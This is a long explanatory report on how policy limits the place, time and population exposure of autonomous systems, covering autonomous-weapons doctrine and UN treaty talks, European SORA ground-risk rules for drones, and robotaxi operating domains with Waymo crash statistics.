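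Trophy, an Israeli system, protects a single tank. Its radar detects an approaching rocket or missile, and a launcher on the turret fires a burst of metal to destroy it just before it arrives. Israel has used Trophy in and around Gaza since 2011, so it often operates close to occupied buildings. It is unlikely to mistake anything civilian for a target, because nothing civilian approaches a tank at the speed of a rocket. However, the burst or the exploding rocket could injure people standing nearby.

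A ship in dangerous waters may leave its Phalanx gun system in automatic mode for longer than most loitering munitions can fly. Phalanx still endangers civilians less than those munitions do, because few civilian objects resemble its targets and a crew is always present. Time limits matter most for weapons that lack these protections.

Even where civilians are kept out, such weapons can endanger other people. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found several causes, including the system's overly broad criteria for identifying such missiles.

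Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1990s, is an exception to the defensive pattern. It can search for hours for enemy air-defence radars and dive onto one that is transmitting. Civilian vans and cars don't emit such signals, so Harpy is unlikely to mistake one for its target. But the person who launches it may not know which radar it will find or who lives near it.

### Ukraine and the move to attack

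The war in Ukraine has brought autonomy into attacks on a large scale, often over land where civilians still live. Armed forces are already using weapons that can select and strike targets without human intervention, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune. But in the best-documented uses, a person still chooses the target or at least the place.

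On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. The service said pilots flew the drones, but some that lost their signal completed the mission using onboard software to follow a planned route. The targets were parked bombers, which are military objectives by nature, on airfields with few civilians. Although the attack took place up to several thousand kilometres from the front, it stayed close to the older pattern of striking military targets where few civilians are present.

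Other Ukrainian units have left more of the targeting process to software. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that these units had used a program from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times to coordinate small groups of drones. Soldiers set a target area, and the drones determined among themselves which would strike and when. The soldiers' choice of area therefore matters more than it does when a pilot clicks on one vehicle, because no person chooses the target later and could make up for a badly drawn area.

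Russia may have gone further. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian forces near Sumy were using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, although Ukrainian specialists had examined the drone's components. A processor that can run image recognition is good evidence of a drone's capabilities, but weaker evidence of how much autonomy its operators allowed it. The same difficulty applies to the reported deaths at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and the unconfirmed test near Chasiv Yar.

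The scale of use is less doubtful. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and nobody can supervise that many as closely as a ship's crew watches its gun. A main reason for putting software on board is also that jamming can cut the operator's link, so the software often takes over just as the operator loses the ability to stop the attack.

None of this makes such strikes unlawful in itself. But armed forces under pressure no longer use autonomous weapons only at sea, around bases or against incoming missiles, so military practice no longer limits where and for how long these weapons operate as it once did.

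### What the United States and Britain require

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The directive is the Pentagon's instruction to its own forces and to the officials who develop and buy weapons. It is not a treaty or a statute, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking any other country.

The 2012 version required autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. The version issued in January 2023 added a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within these constraints must end it or get further operator input before continuing.

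This rule governs fallback, meaning what a system does when it leaves its approved conditions or loses contact. Suppose a commander sets a munition to search a square two kilometres on a side for one hour. Under the directive, it must not attack a truck it has followed outside the square, or keep searching after the hour ends, unless an operator approves. If jamming has cut the link, an operator cannot approve, so the munition has to stop.

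The directive sets no maximum area or time, and no civilian density above which a commander must use a human-controlled weapon. If the commander intends a munition to search 10,000 square kilometres for six hours, it meets this requirement by staying within those limits. The law of war, which the directive requires commanders to follow, might still forbid the launch. But how well the directive's own limit on area protects civilians depends on the area the commander chooses.

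Many new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks, if they fire at objects such as missiles, not people. Phalanx and Trophy closely fit this exemption. The review is a kind of graded limit on autonomy, because weapons that depart from this traditional pattern get more scrutiny. However, the amount of scrutiny depends on the weapon's role and target, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

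British policy puts less weight on limiting the area where a weapon operates. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context. The ministry also argues that live supervision can be an unnecessary restriction, for example when a ship has to shoot down a hypersonic missile faster than a person can react. People can sometimes provide the required involvement by setting the weapon's operating parameters in advance.

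A British commander might therefore comply by drawing a boundary around a search area. The American directive requires the weapon to be able to stay within such a boundary. Neither policy guarantees that autonomous weapons will be kept away from civilians, and a foreign government has no legal means of enforcing either one.

### The ICRC's proposals and the December draft

The ICRC wants stricter limits than either government does, and it wants them set in a treaty. Its proposals have shaped the Geneva talks, which take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the agreement that also produced the rules on incendiary weapons and mines. In 2023 the convention's members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

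The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, worked from a draft that went through repeated revisions. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, came close to the ICRC's list on several points. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

| Subject | What the ICRC proposes | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only military objectives by nature, and never people | "Military objects" |
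| Area | A limit on geographical scope | A limit on geographical scope, and a "defined perimeter" |
| Time | A limit on duration | A limit on duration |
| Scale | A limit on the number of strikes | A limit on the number of engagements |
| Civilians | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Restrictions "to minimize the likelihood of harm" |
| Supervision | People able to supervise, intervene and deactivate in time | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or neutralization, or both |

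The largest difference is in the row on civilians. The munition searching four square kilometres near a town for one hour could satisfy the December draft's measures on area, time and scale, because it would have a defined perimeter, a limited duration and a single engagement. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit launching it while families were still using the roads.

The draft also did not specify the size of any limit, so even a circle with a radius of 200 kilometres is a defined perimeter. The measures were only recommendations, which states "should" adopt, in a document that had no legal force.

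A firmer provision in the same draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if, in the circumstances of its use, its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. This could rule out launching a weapon over a crowded district while allowing the same weapon over open sea. But the provision restates an existing duty, so it helps most with states that already agree on what that duty requires.

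Capping the number of engagements adds protection that limits on area and time do not. Suppose each strike has a one-in-eleven chance (about 9 per cent) of hitting a civilian truck, as in the earlier example of a road near a town, and that the strikes are independent. If the commander authorizes ten strikes in the same square and the same hour, the chance of hitting at least one civilian truck rises to about 61 per cent.

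The draft accepted a self-destruct mechanism in place of supervision by an operator who can intervene. This accommodates underwater weapons and jammed drones, but a timer cannot respond to an evacuation that starts five minutes after launch.

The December text never included the ICRC's demand for a complete ban on using autonomous weapons to target people. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds two arguments to the organisation's concern about wounded and surrendering soldiers. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify the weapons. Both arguments concern places outside any battlefield, where a military commander's perimeter would offer no protection. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeated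 the demand on 3 December.

### From the July draft to the September report

The wording on time and area is older than the restriction on targets. In 2023 the expert group advised states to limit, when necessary, the types of targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. A draft two years later contained nearly the same phrase, which the advocacy group Article 36 (2025) counted among the core elements of effective rules.

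The restriction on targets was easier to remove. In den Bosch circulated a new version on 5 June 2026 and put it into a draft report on 7 July, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That draft no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The December version had used the less exact phrase "military objects", but the ICRC had read it as meaning military objectives by nature and asked for explicit wording to be restored.

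Without that restriction, the limits on time and area matter more, because the commander has to know whether civilian vehicles that match the target profile will enter the area during the search.

The ICRC still regarded the July draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. It singled out the measures for human judgement and control, and warned delegations against making them less detailed.

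Those measures were among the last to be settled. On 3 September, the day before the talks ended, In den Bosch presented another revision and moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal session that evening. According to the United Nations transcript, he described paragraph 37, which set out the measures, as essentially consistent with the group's 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational. Switzerland called the revised text the minimum needed to move forward and warned against diluting it further. Britain thought it clearer and more concise.

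The chair also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and transfers. Under the December version, states were to refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with exceptions for training and countermeasures. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, the text depends more on how commanders use a weapon, which outsiders can't easily inspect.

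The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, In den Bosch told a meeting that the report requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The general advice to limit duration and geographical scope probably survived, since the group had accepted it three years earlier and the last revision stayed close to that wording. The "defined perimeter" is less certain to have survived. It had been in the same sentence as the restriction on targets, and the ICRC's August request concerned only the targets.

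Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also found that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks, but considered it enough to start negotiations.

Even the agreed definition could complicate a limit on area. Paragraph 25 covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third machine fires, and these roles change as the fighting develops. The sensors might be hundreds of kilometres from the target.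 A useful perimeter would have to enclose every place where the network could apply force, wherever its parts are.

All 128 parties to the convention could accept the report partly because it created no obligations. On 3 September, France reminded the other delegations that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. The report recommended that the parties endorse its elements at a conference in November and decide there how to continue.

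### Two more years, and no promise of a treaty

By then many governments wanted to turn the elements into law. In September 2025 Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later more than 70 supported this, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN General Assembly had called, in a non-binding resolution, on the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

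Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led an effort to negotiate a treaty within one year. The effort failed on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The convention works by consensus, so a single opponent can block a mandate. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations, and gave the experts two years to draft it.

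The Guardian account attributes the failure to Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path towards a non-binding agreement. The final mandate was therefore faster than the United States had wanted, but it did not commit anyone to a treaty.

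Russia argued in September, according to the United Nations transcript, that existing law fully covers these weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for additional restrictions. It also said that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that human control is important but each state should choose its own form of control.

That last condition would let each state decide how large an area a weapon may search. Russia can fairly argue that a fixed limit might rule out a precise weapon and lead a state to use a cruder one instead. But Russia has not explained how one state could tell whether another was controlling its weapons if the two define control differently.

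The United States also relies on existing law. Its directive shows that it values limits on time and area, so it disagrees with the treaty states about who sets those limits and whether they are binding. A non-binding agreement would let it keep the directive's flexibility, including the power to waive reviews. Other governments would have to trust it to use this power sparingly.

Austria argues that humans must remain in control and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law of war. It told the September meeting that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. Both Austria and the ICRC see the spread of autonomous weapons as a reason to hurry. Their concern is reasonable given what has happened in Ukraine, since states may find it harder to give up a weapon that their armies already depend on.

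A one-year deadline alone would not have stopped Russia from blocking the result. States that want binding limits could negotiate outside the convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines, but Russia has said that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty could set firmer limits on place and time, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

The mine ban is only a partly encouraging precedent. Many governments gave up anti-personnel mines after military officers concluded that the mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Ukraine and the five countries bordering Russia that have just left the ban are unlikely to think the same of autonomous drones. A treaty that kept autonomous weapons away from civilians but allowed their use against tanks and warships would restrict these countries less than a complete ban.

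## How does population density limit what drones may do?

Unlike the draft texts on autonomous weapons, European drone rules set thresholds, in people per square kilometre, at which the requirements change. These thresholds come from the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for approving flights that are too risky for the basic rules on small drones but do not need full aircraft certification. JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, wrote the current version, *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published its own edition on 29 September 2025. Norway accepted applications under the older version until 31 March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). Norwegian permits last two years, so some operators may fly under the old rules into 2028.

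EASA's *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among third parties on the ground. EASA chose this figure so that drones would endanger these people no more than crewed aircraft do. Because the target limits deaths per flight hour, total deaths can still rise if drones fly more.

The target also implies a limit on how often an operator may lose control of a drone. The limit is at most once every 10,000 flight hours if one crash in 100 would kill somebody, and once every 100,000 hours if one crash in ten would.

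### From density to a ground risk class

The applicant first maps everywhere the drone might fly, including a margin for errors and a buffer on the ground where it might fall. The densest part of that area determines the population band. The band, together with the drone's size and top speed, gives the ground risk class. A drone that exceeds a column's size or speed limit moves to the next column.

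| People per km² | Typical area | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s | Up to 20 m, 120 m/s | Up to 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No uninvolved people | Controlled ground | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | Forest, desert, large farms | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | Small farms | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | Homes on large plots | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
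| Under 5,000 | Suburbs | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | City centres | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | Crowds | 7 | 8 | – | – | – |

Apart from the first row, each step down the table means about ten times as many people in the same area. Each step to the right means a crash would affect about ten times as much ground, from 6.5 square metres for the smallest drones to 65,000 for the largest. Each additional class therefore means a crash would hit roughly ten times as many people. Slow drones of up to 250 grams are an exception, and get class 1 everywhere except over crowds.

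The applicant can then lower the class. Shelter lowers it by one point if most people below are normally indoors and the drone could not break through a roof. EASA generally assumes that drones under 25 kilograms could not. Flying over a market square only when it is nearly empty lowers the class by one point if this reduces the number of people at risk by about 90 per cent, or by two points if the reduction is 99 per cent. A crew that watches the ground and steers around people can lower it by another point. A parachute lowers it by one or two points, depending on how much it reduces the danger of an impact.

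Finally, the applicant combines the ground risk class with an air risk class, from a to d, which reflects the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. This gives one of six assurance levels, from I to VI. The level determines how strictly the operator has to meet 17 safety objectives in areas such as maintenance, crew training and the radio link. If the ground risk class is still above 7, the method does not apply and the flight falls into the category that requires certification.

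### One drone over three places

Suppose a delivery drone is 2.5 metres across, weighs 15 kilograms and can fly at 30 metres per second. It belongs in the second size column. Suppose also that its air risk class is b, meaning it is unlikely to meet a crewed aircraft. The densities below are invented, but the rest follows from the official tables.

| | Farmland | Suburb | City centre |
|---|---|---|---|
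| People per km² | 30 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Initial ground risk class | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Reduction for shelter | None | 1 | 1 |
| Final ground risk class | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Assurance level | III | IV | V |
| Objectives at the strictest standard | 1 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Evidence of safe design | Designer's statement may be enough | EASA verifies the design | EASA type certificate |
| Check on the operator | Audit before the first flight | Operator certificate | Operator certificate |
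| Level with a one-point parachute | II | III | IV |

If everyone were outdoors, a crash would hit about 0.002 people on average over the farmland, 0.2 in the suburb and 1.3 in the city centre. Shelter lowers the suburb and city figures, but the operator cannot claim it over open fields.

The operator could also clear people from the area instead of improving the drone. If police closed part of the city centre so that only people involved in the flight remained anywhere in the area at risk, the ground risk class would fall to 1 and the assurance level to II. The operator would be fully responsible for keeping everyone else out. The earlier example of a munition over a closed road also depended on keeping people out, but a drone operator has to guarantee this for the buffer as well as the flight path.

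Experience can loosen the limits too. In an example from EASA, an operator at level II may fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control, the operator might move to level III and fly over areas with up to 5,000. That record gives about 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one loss of control in 1,000 hours. The operator must also show that the denser area brings no new hazards, or that tests or analysis have dealt with any it does bring.

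### When a drone leaves its permitted area

Containment rules address the risk that a drone permitted to fly over farmland escapes towards a town. A ground buffer surrounds the permitted airspace and is normally at least as wide as the drone's maximum flying height. The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, where nobody may plan a flight but a runaway drone might crash. It extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, but always between 5 and 35 kilometres. For the delivery drone, this is 5.4 kilometres.

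The method uses the average density in the adjacent area, not the maximum, because it assumes that a runaway drone flies in a random direction. This average can be much lower than the density of a town in the area. For example, a town of 20,000 people covering four square kilometres has a density of 5,000 people per square kilometre, but the average over an otherwise empty circle with a radius of 5.4 kilometres is only about 220. The average is a fair measure of the risk if every direction is equally likely, but not if a fault tends to send drones back to a base in the town.

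Large outdoor events within one kilometre count separately. The delivery drone's farmland flight is at level III. Assuming that most people in the adjacent area are indoors, it needs only the lowest standard of containment as long as the average density stays below 50,000 people per square kilometre and no nearby event has more than 40,000 people. With a parachute, the flight drops to level II, and the lowest standard is enough only if the density is below 5,000. A parachute can ease most requirements but tighten this one, because operators at a lower level may lose control more often.

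A drone's chance of leaving its permitted airspace should be below one in 1,000 per flight hour under the low and medium standards, and below one in 10,000 under the high standard. Applicants can instead show that no single failure of a given likelihood, in the drone or in an outside service it relies on, would make it leave. If the drone does leave, someone or something must end the flight immediately. At the medium and high standards, no single failure may carry it past the buffer. A tether or an independent system that ends the flight can meet this requirement.

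A drone that loses its data link may still be able to use its position signal to return to its launch point by itself. If the position signal fails instead, the drone may not detect the boundary, but a pilot with a working link may be able to bring it down. Jamming can cut both at once, which testing one failure at a time may miss. Ending the flight may also mean crashing the drone, so people in the buffer count towards its ground risk class.

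### How American rules treat people below

The American rules for small drones flown within the pilot's sight restrict flights over people by category of drone, not by the number of people per square kilometre. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) created four categories that may fly over people. Three depend on how badly the drone could injure someone, and the fourth requires an airworthiness certificate. Drones in Category 3 may not fly over open-air assemblies.

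UC Drones' *1.3 Operations over People*, a university guide, lists the thresholds. Category 1 is for drones under 250 grams with propeller guards. In Category 2, an impact must cause less severe injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) would. Category 3 raises that limit to 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules). At top speed, the delivery drone has about 6,750 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 200 times the higher limit. An impact might not transfer all of that energy, but the drone would probably still need an airworthiness certificate to fly over a single farm worker.

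The American categories depend mainly on how badly a drone could hurt one person, while the European class also depends on how many people it might hit. The American approach protects a person walking alone better, but it distinguishes less between a quiet street and a busy one.

A proposed American rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, is closer to the European method. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) flying no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, 2025). Operators could get a permit for lower-risk work such as parcel delivery, with limits on drone weight, fleet size and the population density below (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025). Each density category would have its own restrictions, and drones could not fly over open-air assemblies,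 according to PRIA's summary, *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators’ Sight*.

Density would also affect who gives way in the air. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones, except over areas in the highest density category and in some other cases. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the final Part 108 rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had reopened comments on the right-of-way provisions in January.

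### Residents on a map and people on the ground

EASA's glossary defines population density as the number of people *living* in a given area. Maps based on a census can therefore show offices, factories and parks as empty when they are full. Suppose 400 people work in a business park 200 metres square where nobody lives. A map of residents gives it a density of zero, but at noon it has 10,000 people per square kilometre. Using that map would give the delivery drone an initial ground risk class of 3 when it should be 7.

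National authorities may require maps that mark and correct such errors. Operators can also submit their own evidence, including satellite images, site visits and data on how many people are present at different times. But operators have more reason to correct a map that overstates the risk than one that understates it, so the authority has to check for people the map leaves out itself.

Better population data exist. LandScan USA estimates daytime and night-time populations separately in squares about 90 metres across, according to NGA, the American military mapping agency. Its developer, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also produces the population tables for American strike planning. Separate day and night figures would fix much of the error at the business park, though not at a street market that opens once a week. EASA has also worked on guidelines with the EU's statistical office and Joint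 Research Centre, which has mapped how Europe's population moves between day and night.

The measured population density depends on the size of the map's grid squares, even when nobody moves. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the consultancy Egis, gives the example of a single house with four residents. The density is four people per square kilometre if the square is one kilometre on a side, but 100 if it is 200 metres on a side. Because the method uses the densest square, switching to the smaller size would raise the delivery drone's class from 3 to 5 and its assurance level from II to IV. The recommended squares are smaller for drones that fly lower, which makes sense because a low drone drifts less as it falls, but smaller squares also mean that one isolated house can decide the result.

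The density bands also create jumps in the requirements. With shelter, the delivery drone needs level III over an area with 499 people per square kilometre, but over one with 501 it needs level IV, which requires EASA to verify the design. The level then stays the same up to 4,999. Any table with steps has this problem, but applicants can reduce it by using the underlying formula to calculate a class for their own drone.

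Fewer bands would be worse. CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, found the older version too coarse because its three bands were not defined by numbers and the lowest did not distinguish the country's vast, nearly empty areas from more settled ones.

### How often do drones really fail?

EASA links the assurance levels to a maximum rate at which operators may lose control of their drones, but says the levels are not quantitative. Operators usually qualify by showing that they have suitable procedures, training and equipment, not by measuring how often they lose control. If these safeguards work less well than assumed, an operator could follow every rule and still exceed the maximum rate.

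Flight records can test whether a drone is as reliable as assumed, but this is harder when the assumed reliability is high. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a drone fails less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 flight hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight by one drone. A large fleet could reach that total quickly, provided that its drones, crews and conditions are similar enough for their flight hours to be pooled.

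People also disagree about what counts as loss of control. EASA's definition includes situations whose outcome depends largely on "providence", as well as unplanned emergency terminations inside the permitted area. In comments EASA published, S. Pizziol pressed for a consistent definition across the regulators' documents.

*Ground Risk Model for UAVs* (2023) raises a different problem. In a dense crowd, where a crash is already almost certain to kill somebody, the ground risk class can keep rising when the probability of a death does not. But more crowding can still increase the number of deaths, which the European target measures.

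The target does not cover other harms. EASA wants the risk of damage to critical infrastructure, such as an electricity substation, assessed separately with the organisations that run it. The method also excludes privacy and the added dangers of carrying explosives or weapons.

### Piloted and automated flight

A drone gets the same ground risk class over a given area whether a pilot controls it directly or it follows a programmed route, because it would hit the same people if it fell. The European method therefore limits flight itself in denser places, mainly by demanding more evidence of safety, and does not require humans to make more of the decisions there.

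EASA calls a flight autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene. If the drone flies itself but a pilot monitors it and can change its course, EASA calls the flight automatic. The method allows for designs so automated that no pilot can intervene, but their operators must still meet the safety objectives for their assurance level.

Some requirements for automation increase with density. Starting at level III, operators must show the authority that the drone automatically protects itself against pilot errors that would push it beyond its flight limits, and at levels V and VI they must meet the strictest standard. A parachute can earn two points if it opens automatically, but only one if the pilot has to open it. Software may be better than a distant pilot at these tasks because they require a fast response to a fault and no judgment about who is below or what they are doing.

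## Where may driverless cars and robots operate alone?

Driverless taxis carry passengers through the centre of San Francisco, among crowds, cyclists and double-parked vans. Unlike European rules for drones, American rules for these cars do not set a population density. California requires a company to name the conditions its cars can handle and produce evidence from those conditions.

### The operational design domain

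A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. The term comes from a standard by the engineering body SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition, which covers weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One car drives itself only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where lane markings are good. Another drives itself only within a mapped area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

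All the conditions of a car's domain must hold at once, so fog can put even a parked car outside it. A boundary on a map would not show this change. A public authority sets a speed limit for everyone on the road, but each manufacturer chooses the domain for its own system, so two companies can have different domains on the same street.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a manufacturer to name its chosen domain in its permit application. The manufacturer must also certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside that domain.

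SAE also sorts automated cars into levels. At Level 3, a person in the driver's seat must take over when the car alerts them. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the car does all the driving within its domain and nobody needs to supervise it. A Level 5 car, which does not exist yet, would have no domain limits.

### How permission widens

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to offer a service to the public. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles of driving, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe. A company that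 already has a permit and wants to widen its domain must update the safety case and test for another 25,000 miles throughout the new domain. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the 2026 rules did not change (Covington, 2026).

The test mileage proves little by itself. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have about an 83 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. A company would need nearly 800,000 miles with no injury crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better than human drivers. Most of the evidence that the cars are safe therefore has to come from the safety case.

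For heavy driverless trucks, California combines this approach with a limit on where they may drive. They may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except to reach their operating domain, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department wanted to keep them from making unnecessary detours through sensitive places such as residential areas.

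Germany's Road Traffic Act has provided for driverless vehicles since 2021. A human supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes, but need not watch it all the time. A federal agency approves the vehicle and a state authority approves the area where it may operate, so a state can refuse a route through one town centre without disputing the vehicle's design. Californian cities have no such power. In August 2023, the state's Public Utilities Commission approved a large expansion of robotaxi services despite San Francisco's objections.

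Waymo carried the public on ordinary streets for years before it took them on motorways, although motorways have no pedestrians or cyclists. It opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. It began taking members of the public on motorways in November 2025. One reason to leave motorways until late is speed. A car at 65 miles per hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, and stopping in a lane is far more dangerous when the traffic behind is moving that fast.

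### What the crash data show

The best independent evidence comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same areas and years. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even very minor collisions to the federal government, so the researchers read each description and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

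Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 59 to 75 per cent, but it covers only chance variation in those 64 crashes, not the uncertainty from deciding which crashes to keep. People fail to report about half of their crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo publishes newer figures covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It compares its cars with all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and tired ones, and gives more weight to neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crashes that injured anyone were 82 per cent less frequent, and those with a serious injury or death were 95 per cent less frequent. The published counts imply confidence intervals of roughly 79 to 85 per cent and 85 to 99 per cent. The second is wider because Waymo's cars had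 only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

Insurance claims don't depend on which crashes people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. The study found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving the latest cars.

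Injury figures overstate the safety of driverless cars in one respect. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found, from federal reports on all American operators, that about half of driverless crashes happen with nobody in the car, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes injury. It does not affect the figures for pedestrians, who are the third parties a limit on autonomy is supposed to protect. Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

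The two main sources disagree about whether the advantage is larger in a dense city:

| City | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Difference in injury crashes (Waymo) | Difference in police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% | +4% |
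| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% | −35% |
| Atlanta area | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% | Not studied |

By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's cars have 1.2 times as many. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) finds that Waymo's cars improve on human drivers by much less in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The two studies measure different things, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that IIHS's low San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people report.

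Both sources nonetheless find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in San Francisco. A rule that allowed driverless cars only where few people live would have kept them off those streets, and human drivers would have driven many of the same miles and caused more injuries. Human drivers also crash at a similar rate in the Atlanta area and San Francisco, although Atlanta has only about a fifth as many residents per square kilometre. Population density is therefore an unreliable guide even to how dangerous a city's roads are.

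These results come from one company, because the others do not publish their driverless mileage. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers also leaves out motorways, so it cannot show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers there. Much of this evidence did not exist in August 2023, when California allowed Waymo and Cruise to run paid services at any hour throughout San Francisco.

### School buses and emergency scenes

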